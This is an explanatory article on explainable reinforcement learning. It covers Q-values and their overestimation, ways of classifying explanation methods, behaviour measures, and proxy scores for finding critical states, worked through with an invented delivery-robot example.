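# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent's decisions: local explanations, global explanations and critical states

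## How a reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. Its uses include video games, robotics, driving cars, climate control and navigating balloons in the stratosphere, according to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). Many of these agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and a person can't find out why the agent braked or turned left by reading the network's numbers. Research that tries to explain such decisions is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers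 in this field.

Performance figures alone are not enough to understand an agent. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has driven more than a million miles without an accident, but still has no way of knowing which situations the car cannot handle.

### States, actions and rewards

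At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment (everything outside the agent) then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. For a delivery robot, the state might be a camera image and a battery level, and the actions might be moves in four directions. The reward might be positive for a completed delivery, strongly negative for a fall and zero otherwise. Designers choose the rewards, and the agent has to learn which behaviour earns them.

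A state contains only what the agent's inputs contain. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door that could match many places in a building, each requiring a different action. An agent that receives only the image cannot tell those places apart, so an accurate explanation of its decision cannot be based on which door it was.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, written π(a|s), and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an episode.

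Agents learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given time step onward. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting slightly lowers an agent's return when it takes longer to reach a reward. In a worked example from *Reinforcement Learning*, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1, given at the end. An agent that gets there in 15 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count toward the return.

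### Values and Q-values

Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. A robot that turns correctly at a junction may receive nothing until it reaches the customer's door forty steps later, and any of those forty actions might deserve the credit. Luck makes this worse, since a good outcome can follow a bad decision. Pignatelli and colleagues survey attempts to solve this credit assignment problem and illustrate it with a very small task. The agent has two possible actions in every state and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a particular square. Its first action determines whether it succeeds, whatever it does afterwards. Someone who watched a successful episode would see a series of actions followed by success, even though only the first made a difference.

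Judging an action requires comparing it with the other actions available in the same state, taking into account everything that would follow each one. Two quantities are used for this comparison. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, even if its policy would have chosen another action, and then follows the policy. The expected return is an average over the randomness in the environment and the policy, so the return in any single episode can be higher or lower.

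An agent with a Q-value for every action can act by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. During training it usually also takes occasional random actions, because otherwise it might never discover that an action it rarely tries is better. Other algorithms train a network to output action probabilities directly, and some of these, called actor-critic methods, also learn a value function or a Q-function. An explainer is limited to what it can compute from the Q-values, action probabilities or state values that the agent provides.

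### A delivery robot in three states

The following example is constructed and its numbers are invented. A delivery robot has four moves, and its Q-values in three states are these:

| State | Best move | Second | Third | Worst | What the other moves do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 | All three cost a little time |
| Ledge | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | −15 | Two cost a little time; one falls down the stairs |
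| Fork | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None of the three completes the delivery |

The small differences come from discounting. With γ at 0.99, one wasted step reduces a return of 10 to 9.9, two reduce it to about 9.8, and four to about 9.6. The −15 at the ledge includes the penalty for the fall. At the fork, the three wrong moves lead through doors that lock behind the robot, so the episode ends without a reward.

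If the robot always takes its best move, the value V of the state is 10 in all three places. The places differ in how their four Q-values are spread, which is not visible in V. It is not obvious in which state the choice of move matters most. A fall from the ledge is by far the worst outcome, but a robot moving at random there would avoid it three times out of four, whereas at the fork it would lose the delivery three times out of four. The criticality of a state is how much the choice of action there affects the return, and researchers have several ways of scoring it.

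In real tasks, too, the choice of action matters much more in some states than in others. Huang and colleagues describe a self-driving car on an empty stretch of highway, where it hardly matters whether the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side. If a vehicle in front slams on its brakes, however, the car must slow down at once. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same observation about Enduro, an Atari racing game in which steering left or right matters only when a collision is close. In the game Seaquest, they measured an average difference of about 0.04 between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, while the average value of a state was about 15. An error of a third of one per cent in a single Q-value would be enough to reverse the ranking of two such actions.

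### Learned Q-values and the returns that really follow

The robot's Q-values above are correct by assumption, but a real agent has only estimates. The real Q-value of an action is the average return the agent would get if it took that action and then followed its policy. This value depends on the environment and the policy. The learned Q-value is the number the agent's network outputs. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, use separate symbols for the two and call it overestimation when the learned value exceeds the real one.

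Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning these estimates, shows where errors come from. After each step the agent corrects its estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size. Suppose the robot's estimate for moving forward in the corridor is 9.4. It moves, receives no reward, and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimated value of 10. With γ at 0.99, the target is 9.9. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 9.4 to 9.45. Over many such updates, a distant reward comes to affect the estimates for earlier states, one state further back at a time.

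But the target is itself an estimate, and taking the maximum biases it upward. If several actions are equally good and their estimates err at random, the highest estimate will tend to be too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed that for m equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For a robot with four moves that is 0.6, three times the gap between the best and second-best moves in the corridor. The overestimate then spreads to earlier states through their targets.

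Q-values can also be wrong for actions the agent has never tried. The network outputs a Q-value for every action, including those absent from its training data, and these values may be far too high because no experience has corrected them. Suppose the delivery robot learned only from recorded trips in which no robot ever went down the stairs. Its network might output a Q-value of 10.2 for the fatal move at the ledge, when the real value is −15. The robot would step off the ledge, and an explanation computed from its Q-values would show all four moves there as about equally good.

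Van Hasselt and colleagues measured these errors by comparing trained agents' estimates with the discounted rewards the agents actually collected. The agents used DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network. In the six Atari games the researchers plotted, DQN's estimates consistently ended above the real returns, sometimes vastly so, and in the two most extreme games the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to select the best next action and an older copy of it to evaluate that action. This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. A decade later, Nagarajan and colleagues tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found overestimation in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their own method, which trains two Q-functions that correct each other, reduced the overestimation in 42 of the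 games, but the version with two fully separate networks often produced estimates that were too low.

An agent can still play well because, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, an error that raises every value equally leaves the order of the actions unchanged. If the robot's network added 5 to all four Q-values in the corridor, the robot would move exactly as before. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the Q-values are accurate. Errors damage the policy when they are uneven and change the order of the actions.

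The usual check, comparing estimates with collected returns, tests only the actions the agent took. It gives no evidence about the three moves the robot passed over, and any statement about how much a choice mattered depends on those moves. To find the real Q-value of a rejected move, someone has to put the agent back in the same state, force the move, let the policy continue, and average the returns over enough runs. This is feasible in a simulator but much less feasible at the top of a real staircase.

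### Why a trained network is hard to read

Even perfectly accurate Q-values would show only how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. The reasons for the preference lie in the network that computes them. The DQN that van Hasselt and colleagues studied takes the last four frames of a game as input and outputs one Q-value per action, using about 1.5 million parameters that training adjusted together. A programmer could write "stay away from stairs" as a line of code that others can find, but training produces no such line. Whatever keeps the robot off the stairs may be spread over thousands of parameters that also affect its other behavior.

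Listing what the agent does in every state is impractical. Thirty on/off sensors allow more than a billion states, and camera images allow far more. Huang and colleagues say it is impossible to examine what a robot would do in all of them, and propose looking at a small number of important states.

Although an agent's network is hard to read, researchers can sometimes work out how it chooses actions. Two teams have examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports plans inside the agent's network, although nobody had programmed it to plan ahead. The researchers first looked for internal activity that represents concepts relevant to planning, then traced how the plans formed, and finally altered the plans directly, which changed the agent's behaviour.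 The last step matters most, because a network can contain information that has no influence on the action. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineered much of the machinery that builds the plan. It also reports that the agent's solve rate rises by 4.7% if the network processes the first picture ten times before the agent moves, as one would expect if it uses the extra time to plan. Both studies cover the same type of agent in the same game, and their methods are still far from a routine that an engineer could apply to any robot.

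Most explanations cover less than the full mechanism. Saulières reports two common distinctions between them. A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, such as why the robot turned left at the fork, whereas a global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance that the robot avoids stairs even when that means a detour. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the agent unchanged. The alternative is to build the agent so that people can read its policy directly, as a short list of rules or a small decision tree.

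## Choosing what to explain: one action, one episode, a recurring behaviour or the whole policy

Suppose the delivery robot has dropped several parcels this month. Its operator might want to know why it let go of the last one, when that trip went wrong, why it keeps dropping parcels, or how it will behave in an unfamiliar building. A good answer to one question may be useless for the others. Explanation methods differ in which question they can be used to answer and in what they need from the agent, and surveys classify them in several competing ways.

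### Scope and timing

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify methods by scope (local or global) and by timing (post-hoc or intrinsic). They call an agent "intrinsic" if people can understand it directly. They took this classification from general research on explainable AI, and *TREX* (2026) still describes it as commonly used.

A table of Q-values is a simple example of an intrinsic explanation. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) notes that in a task with few states and actions, a user can see why the agent prefers an action by looking up the Q-values. The developers of a robot with a camera would probably have to train a neural network and apply a post-hoc method, such as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected the robot's action.

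An engineer who receives a finished agent can use only post-hoc methods to explain it, whereas a team that has not yet trained its agent could choose a readable one. Puiutta and Veith describe a trade-off between the two approaches. Explanations of a readable agent are usually accurate, but its simplicity tends to hurt its performance. Post-hoc methods don't affect the agent's performance, but they make it harder to get a simple and satisfying explanation.

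One of their own examples suggests that a readable policy does not always perform much worse. PIRL (programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning) produces a policy as a program in a readable language. In a simulated car race, a neural network drove faster laps, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on unfamiliar tracks. The experiments used only symbolic inputs, so they do not show that a readable program could drive from camera images.

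Some methods must be set up before training, even though the finished policy is still an unreadable network. Reward decomposition splits the reward into meaningful parts, such as delivery, speed and safety, and the agent learns separate Q-values for each part. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization* puts methods that extend the learning algorithm in a separate category, between readable agents and post-hoc methods.

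Explanation methods can also be either model-specific, which means they work for only one type of agent, or model-agnostic, which means they work for any type, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Saulières describes one version, Kernel SHAP, as model-agnostic and another, DeepSHAP, as specific to neural networks. Even model-agnostic methods need some access to the agent. Kernel SHAP has to feed it altered inputs and record its outputs, so someone who has only videos of the robot can't use it.

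### Classifications designed for reinforcement learning

Methods for explaining a program that labels photographs can also be grouped by scope and timing. These categories leave out what is particular to reinforcement learning, where rewards shape the behaviour and each action affects later states. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) therefore group methods by the part of the agent they explain in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières's later survey has the same title).

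Explanations in their feature-importance group identify the inputs that affected a single action, such as the dark edge at the top of the stairs. Those in the "learning process and MDP" group refer to training experiences, rewards or the way the environment responds. For example, one might identify the training trips on which the robot learned to avoid stairs. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.) Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour, such as a habit of taking the lift.

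Milani and colleagues also compare what these groups leave out. Feature importance gives the immediate context of an action but not the plan it belongs to. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that the inputs that influenced an action do not show how it serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. The edge of the stairs may explain why the robot turned, but not whether it was heading for the lift or back to its charger. Explanations of the learning process generally need extra information or learning during training, so they are rarely available for a finished agent. Policy-level summaries deliberately leave out detail so that people can understand them.

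*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) addresses the missing plan by classifying explanations by time horizon as well as by scope and timing. Reactive explanations cover only the immediate moment, while proactive ones also cover the future the agent anticipates, for example by simulating what happens next.

Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. The target can be a policy, a sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action. Separating the target from the technique makes it easier to compare techniques for the same target. It also reveals gaps in the research. For example, only 13 of the surveyed works explain sequences.

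### The same method under different labels

These classifications often disagree about individual methods. Puiutta and Veith call PIRL intrinsic because people can read the finished program. But PIRL searches for a program that imitates a trained neural network, so Saulières lists it as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original policy. Milani and colleagues also treat PIRL as a conversion of an existing policy, but they classify it under feature importance, whereas Saulières classifies it as an explanation of the policy.

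Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this kind of overlap. They argue that a policy written as a program also explains the agent's long-term goals, so it could equally belong at the policy level. They also object to classifying methods by scope and timing, because this ignores rewards and other components of reinforcement learning. They instead sort methods by whether each explains the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task.

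Researchers disagree even more about how to classify reward decomposition. Puiutta and Veith label it post-hoc and global. Saulières files it under explanations of single actions, since it compares the Q-values of two actions in one state. Milani and colleagues place it under the learning process and point out that the designer has to split the reward before any learning occurs, which makes the post-hoc label hard to defend. The other classifications mostly reflect different uses of the method.

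Researchers have not agreed on a single way to classify explanation methods. In 2026, Baier and colleagues were still calling for a unified taxonomy that would also cover planning and robotics. So someone choosing a method has to check what it produces and what it requires, rather than rely on its label.

### Recurring behaviours

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, combined three surveys, including those of Milani and Saulières, and counted the papers by what they explain:

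| What the method explains | Example question about the delivery robot | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did it turn left at this step? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which steps of this trip decided the outcome? | 11 |
| Policy | How does it generally choose its moves? | 192 |
| Objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | How did it come to act this way? | 17 |

Nine in ten of these papers explain actions or policies. The exact numbers are less reliable, because the surveys overlap and the counts depend on how each survey classifies papers. For example, Saulières classifies decision trees as explanations of the policy, although a tree also explains each individual action.

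Rachum and colleagues argue that none of the five targets suits a recurring fault. One of their examples is a group of warehouse robots that "played chicken", driving toward each other at high speed and turning away at the last moment. Three robots eventually collided and caused a large fire. An explanation of one near miss may depend on circumstances specific to that episode. An explanation of the whole policy would also cover stacking boxes and scanning barcodes, which are unrelated to the fault.

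Their other example is a music recommender that plays the same song in response to 10% of queries. The song is a reasonable choice each time, and the only fault is how often it comes up, so explaining any single action would not reveal the problem.

To make such a pattern something that a method can explain, they define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy:

m: Π → ℝ

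Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the set of real numbers. A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The definition follows from four properties they attribute to behaviours: a behaviour consists of actions the agent tends to choose, it recurs across episodes, it comes in degrees, and it concerns only certain states or certain aspects of the actions.

Many of their example measures average an action's probability over a fixed collection of states D:

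m(π) = average of π(a|s) over the states s in D

Suppose the operator suspects that the delivery robot drives at people. The operator collects four states in which someone stands directly ahead, and finds that the robot moves forward with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The measure is the average of these, 0.7. If retraining lowers the probabilities to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the measure falls to 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) The calculation requires no new trips, since it uses only the policy's probabilities in states that the operator already has. The operator can usually also calculate how a small change to each of the network's parameters would raise or lower the measure.

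A measure can also compare two actions. The difference π(a₁|s) − π(a₂|s) is how much more likely the agent is to choose a₁ than a₂ in state s. If s is the only state in the collection, explaining this difference means explaining a single decision. At the other extreme, Rachum and colleagues note that the expected return also assigns a number to each policy. The definition is therefore very broad, and most of the effort goes into finding a measure that captures the fault.

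They demonstrate this in a driving simulator with a four-lane highway. They picked six states in which the agent had moved left, moved right or accelerated and then crashed two time steps later, and averaged the probabilities of those actions. During training, the agent first learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, which raised its survival rate from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up and had more collisions, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. Their measure tracks the dangerous behaviour, but the researchers had to look at the components of the reward to explain it.

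Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing explanation methods could be applied to a behaviour measure instead of the return or a single action. One would look for the training experiences that raised the measure, another would calculate how much each input contributes to it, and the third would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings the measure to a chosen level. The paper does not implement any explanation method, and whether these three would produce useful explanations is still unknown.

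Choosing the states is also difficult. A measure of overtaking built from states where the car in front is 20 metres away may give a low score to an agent that overtakes at 10 metres. A policy may also assign arbitrary probabilities to actions in states it never visits, and these can distort the measure. A behaviour such as overtaking takes several actions at different times, so a good measure has to combine them.

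For some users, searching for examples is easier. ASQ-IT, a tool that Rachum and colleagues discuss, lets a person specify how a scene should start and end, then plays matching clips from recordings. It might show the operator every trip on which the robot approached a person and turned away. The operator would see what happened but would not get a measure of how strongly the robot shows the behaviour.

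### When a local explanation becomes a global one

Researchers usually find critical states one at a time, using a local calculation. For example, the robot's four Q-values at the fork are enough to show that its choice there matters. But Huang and colleagues show people a set of critical states to help them make a global judgement, which is whether to trust the policy as a whole.

Authors classify this kind of work inconsistently. EDGE predicts the final reward of an episode and identifies the time steps that contributed to it. Saulières classifies it as a sequence-level method, while Milani and colleagues group it with reward decomposition. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it a global explanation of the policy. They call AIRS, which also identifies critical time steps, a local method because it does so for one chosen trajectory.

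Explanations based on inputs can also cover a single action or the whole policy. SHAP scores the inputs in one state, but some researchers calculate the scores along whole episodes and present them as an explanation of the policy. SVERL-P measures how much each input contributes to the agent's return. Its local version alters the policy in a single state, and its global version alters it in every state. A decision tree serves both purposes without any change, because one path through the tree explains one action and the complete tree describes the policy.

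Averaging over many states can hide information. If an input has an average importance of 0.1 over a hundred states, it may have a weak influence in all of them, or an importance of 1 in ten states and none in the other ninety. For the delivery robot, those ten states could be the ones at the top of the stairs. Selecting only the most critical states can miss bad behaviour in ordinary corridors.

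It therefore helps to ask which states an explanation covers and how they were chosen. The Q-values at one fork support a claim about that fork, but a claim that the robot is careful at forks in general requires a varied sample of forks, preferably including some where it failed.

### Matching the question to a method

*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies and links the methods to questions users might ask, such as how to get the agent to do something. Choosing a method by question is practical because users know their question before they know the name of a category. For questions about the whole policy, *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) identifies three main answers: a readable representation of the policy or task, demonstrations of the agent's behaviour, and logical rules that describe it.

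The choice also depends on whether the agent can be run in its environment or only recordings are available. EDGE and AIRS work from recordings collected in advance. Cheng and colleagues warn that the accuracy of such methods depends heavily on the quality of the recordings, and that they are poor at judging states the recordings do not contain. StateMask, which learns at which time steps random actions do little harm, does not rely on old recordings but has to interact with the environment. That is usually acceptable in a simulator, but random actions could be dangerous on a real robot, for example near a staircase.

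When comparing two agents, their average returns show which one earns more reward in the tested episodes, but not where the agents differ. Saulières found only two methods for finding such differences. One looks for states where the agents' performance differs, and the other looks for differences in their preferences.

Published results offer limited help in choosing between methods that answer the same question. Saulières counts 238 papers as directly within the field, and only 55 of them compare their explanations with those of another method. The following table lists common failures, but a particular method may have others.

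| User's question | Kind of method | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Saliency map or other scores for the inputs | The network's internals, or its outputs for altered inputs | People read reasons into the scores that the agent did not have |
| Why this action and not another? | Comparison of the expected outcomes | Q-values, sometimes separate ones for each part of the reward, or a simulator | The estimate for the rejected action is wrong |
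| Which moments decided the episode? | Proxy score for criticality | Q-values or action probabilities | The agent's own estimates are misleading |
| Which moments decided the episode? | Replay with changed actions | A simulator that can return to a chosen state | Reliable averages take many runs |
| Which moments decided the episode? | Model trained to find decisive steps | Recordings with rewards, or a simulator | The model misjudges states that were rare in its training data |
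| Why does it keep doing this? | Behaviour measure, combined with an explanation method | Action probabilities in a chosen set of states | The chosen states miss other forms of the same behaviour |
| What will it do elsewhere? | Policy summary | Recordings or a simulator, often with Q-values | Extreme moments crowd out ordinary behaviour |
| What will it do elsewhere? | Surrogate, such as a decision tree | The agent's actions in many states | The surrogate and the agent act differently in new situations |
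| Which agent is better, and where? | Policy comparison | Both agents, and a simulator or shared set of states | Differences outside the compared states go unnoticed |

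## Scoring states from the agent's own values and probabilities

A proxy score is a quick estimate of how critical a state is, computed from Q-values or action probabilities that the agent already produces. It takes one pass through the agent's network and a line of arithmetic, so an explainer can score every time step of a long recording without running the environment again. Researchers have proposed several scores, and they often disagree. The delivery robot's Q-values were 10, 9.8, 9.8 and 9.6 in the corridor, 10, 9.9, 9.9 and −15 at the ledge, and 10, 0, 0 and 0 at the fork, which gives these results:

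| Proxy score | Corridor | Ledge | Fork | Ranked most critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest Q-value | 0.4 | 25 | 10 | Ledge |
| Highest minus average Q-value | 0.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 | Fork |
| Highest minus second-highest Q-value | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | Fork |
| Variance of the Q-values | 0.02 | 117 | 18.8 | Ledge |
| Entropy of the action probabilities (low means critical) | 1.38 | 1.10 | 0.0015 | Fork |

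### Highest minus lowest: is there a disastrous action?

The simplest score is the difference between the best and the worst Q-value:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) uses I(s) to decide when one agent should advise another. A trained teacher agent watches a beginner and can suggest an action only a limited number of times. In each state the beginner reaches, the teacher computes I(s) and gives advice if it is at least a threshold t. Advice would be wasted in a state where all actions have the same Q-value, because it doesn't matter which one the beginner takes. Torrey and Taylor tested this in Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. I(s) peaked occasionally during an episode, as one would expect in a game where a few moves can be fatal and many others matter little.

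Saulières traces the formula to work by Clouse in 1996, and Torrey and Taylor point out that Clouse used it to estimate how confident a learner was. They argue that it measures importance better when the Q-values come from a fully trained teacher. A beginner's Q-values may be far apart only because it has tried one action more often than another.

Amir and Amir (2018) adopted the score in *HIGHLIGHTS* to select clips for policy summaries. In their example of driving in a city, missing a turn hardly matters if the next one leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS, with this score, as the baseline in its user study.

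The ledge gets the highest score, 25, because one of its moves is fatal. It would get the same score if three of its four moves led down the stairs, since the score depends only on the best and worst values. The score is therefore suitable for finding states where a disaster is possible, but it doesn't measure how easily the disaster could happen.

### Highest minus average: how much does a random action cost?

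Huang and colleagues define critical states as those in which acting randomly gives a much worse result than acting optimally. Their score subtracts the average Q-value from the highest, where |A| is the number of actions:

C(s) = max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a)

At the ledge, the average Q-value is 3.7, so a random move lowers the expected return by 6.3. At the fork, the average is 2.5 and the loss is 7.5. The fork ranks first because three of its four moves lose the delivery. If the Q-values are correct, this score is exactly the expected loss from taking one random action and then going back to the policy. This makes it the closest of the five scores to true criticality, which also covers several random actions in a row.

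For an agent that has only a state-value function V, the explainer can compute the same score from estimated Q-values. It estimates each Q-value by trying the action for one step in a simulator and adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the new state.

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, arrived at nearly the same formula from another direction. They gave agents an additional "lazy" action that hands the decision to a default policy, and charged a penalty η (eta) each time an agent chose an action itself. They proved that the best strategy is to take control only when the "lazy gap" exceeds the penalty:

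G(s) = max Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, a) when the default policy picks the action)

If the default policy picks all actions with equal probability, the lazy gap has the same formula as Huang and colleagues' score, but its Q-values also include the penalties the agent expects to incur later. The meaning of the lazy gap depends on the default policy. If the default is an existing controller, for instance, a high lazy gap marks a state where the new agent can do noticeably better than that controller.

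Jacq and colleagues trained such agents on Atari games with a random default policy. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent took control only moments before it had to hit the ball. In Private Eye, an agent that chose about 20% of its actions scored higher than a standard DQN, and in Zaxxon an agent reached 80% of the DQN's score while choosing fewer than 30%. These results are good evidence that random actions do little harm in many states of these games, because the agents actually took random actions there. But these agents had learned to play this way. An engineer who applies the formula to an already trained agent gets a score for each state without testing whether the agent can act randomly in the low-scoring ones.

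### Highest minus second-highest: is there only one good action?

Another score compares the best action only with the runner-up:

g(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

Theorists call this difference the action gap and use it to study how errors affect learning. According to *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), an agent is less likely to choose the wrong action when the gap is large, but loses more value if it does. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the same formula and credits Huber and colleagues with introducing it to policy summaries in 2020, as a replacement for the highest value minus the lowest. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) applies it to agents that play Pac-Man.

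The fork scores 10 because only one move completes the delivery. The ledge scores 0.1, less than the corridor, because it has three good moves and the formula leaves out the fatal one. An engineer using this score to place a safety barrier would miss the stairs. The score is more useful for finding moments when the agent had to choose one particular action, which can reveal skill.

Jacq and colleagues compared the lazy gap with two other scores, highest minus second-highest Q-value and highest minus lowest, in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The lazy gap was high only for important actions, such as picking up the key and passing through doors. Highest minus second-highest was about equally high along the whole best route. Highest minus lowest depended mainly on how close the agent was to the treasure, perhaps because of discounting.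 The treasure is the only reward, so Q-values are larger near it, and a wasted step loses more value in absolute terms. The comparison favours the lazy gap, but it covers one simple task, and Jacq and colleagues, who proposed the lazy gap, judged the results by eye.

### Entropy: how many actions would the agent accept?

Some agents provide action probabilities but no Q-values. For these, Huang and colleagues also define critical states by the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions:

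H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold. Entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it picks four actions equally often. (The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm.)

The robot's Q-values must be converted to probabilities before its entropy can be calculated. A common method is the softmax, which makes each probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ (tau) is called the temperature. With τ at 1, the probabilities in the corridor are about 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and the entropy is close to its maximum. At the ledge, the three safe moves have probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and the fatal one has a probability of practically zero. The entropy there is 1.10, about what a nearly even choice among three actions would give. At the fork, the robot picks the correct door 99.99% of the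 time, so the entropy is nearly 0.

Entropy therefore roughly measures how many actions the agent finds acceptable, and it depends very little on how bad the others are. If the fall reduced the robot's return by 15 points instead of 25, the entropy at the ledge would still be 1.10.

A more serious problem is that many trained policies are nearly deterministic. An agent trained only to maximise its return is not rewarded for varying its actions, even when two are almost equally good. If the temperature τ is 0.02 instead of 1, the robot's entropy falls to about 0.001 in the corridor, 0.08 at the ledge and almost 0 at the fork. Almost any threshold would then classify all three states as critical, and the empty corridor would rank above the ledge.

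Huang and colleagues avoided this by training their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as return. It maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [rₜ + α H(sₜ)]

where α sets how much entropy is worth compared with reward. An agent trained this way learns to act randomly where its action makes little difference and to be decisive where it matters. The method requires a decision before training, so it is no help to someone who has received a finished, nearly deterministic agent. The entropies also depend on the designer's choice of α.

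Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found that scores based on Q-values were more reliable. They observed that a policy can increase its entropy by exploiting features of the environment, such as action clipping. Clipping replaces any action outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a car can steer only between −1 and 1. A policy that outputs random values from 1 to 3 has high entropy, but the car always turns fully to one side.

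Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat low entropy as a sign that the agent is certain what to do and has learned that part of the task well. They divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of actions, so that it always runs from 0 to 1, and usually estimate the probabilities by counting the agent's past actions. The robot's three states would then score 0.99, 0.79 and 0.001. Certainty and criticality often go together in a well-trained agent, but a poorly trained one can be certain about trivial choices and still undecided about important ones. For example, a robot that had rarely encountered forks might choose all four doors about equally often, and the resulting high entropy would wrongly suggest that the fork isn't critical.

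### Variance: how widely do the outcomes differ?

Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, describe criticality as proportional to the variance of the Q-values across the actions:

Var(s) = (1/|A|) Σ [Q(s, a) − average Q]²

To speed up learning, a human trainer tells the agent how critical a situation is without saying what to do, as a driving instructor might say "watch out". The agent uses this to decide how many steps to look ahead when it updates its Q-values.

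Variance is highest at the ledge, because squaring the differences gives the fall a very large weight. It also doesn't distinguish a state with one good action from a state with one bad action. Q-values of 10, 0, 0 and 0 have a variance of 18.75, and so do 10, 10, 10 and 0. A random move would lose the delivery three times out of four in the first state and once in four in the second. Subtracting the average Q-value from the highest separates the two states, with scores of 7.5 and 2.5.

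### When the Q-values are wrong

All of these scores, except an entropy computed from a policy's own probabilities, rely on learned Q-values for actions that the agent may have hardly tried. An error that raises all the Q-values equally cancels out in the subtraction, but uneven errors can hide a critical state. The robot trained only on recordings without falls had a Q-value of 10.2 for the fatal move, so the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values at the ledge would be 0.3 instead of 25, smaller than the gap in the corridor. Combining this score with the other Q-value scores would not help, because they would all use the same wrong number.

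Errors can also make an unimportant state look critical. In van Hasselt and colleagues' example, four actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Every score should be 0, but on average the highest value minus the lowest would be 1.2, the highest minus the average 0.6, and the highest minus the second-highest 0.4. These are all at least as large as the robot's true scores in the corridor, so small differences between scores may be just noise.

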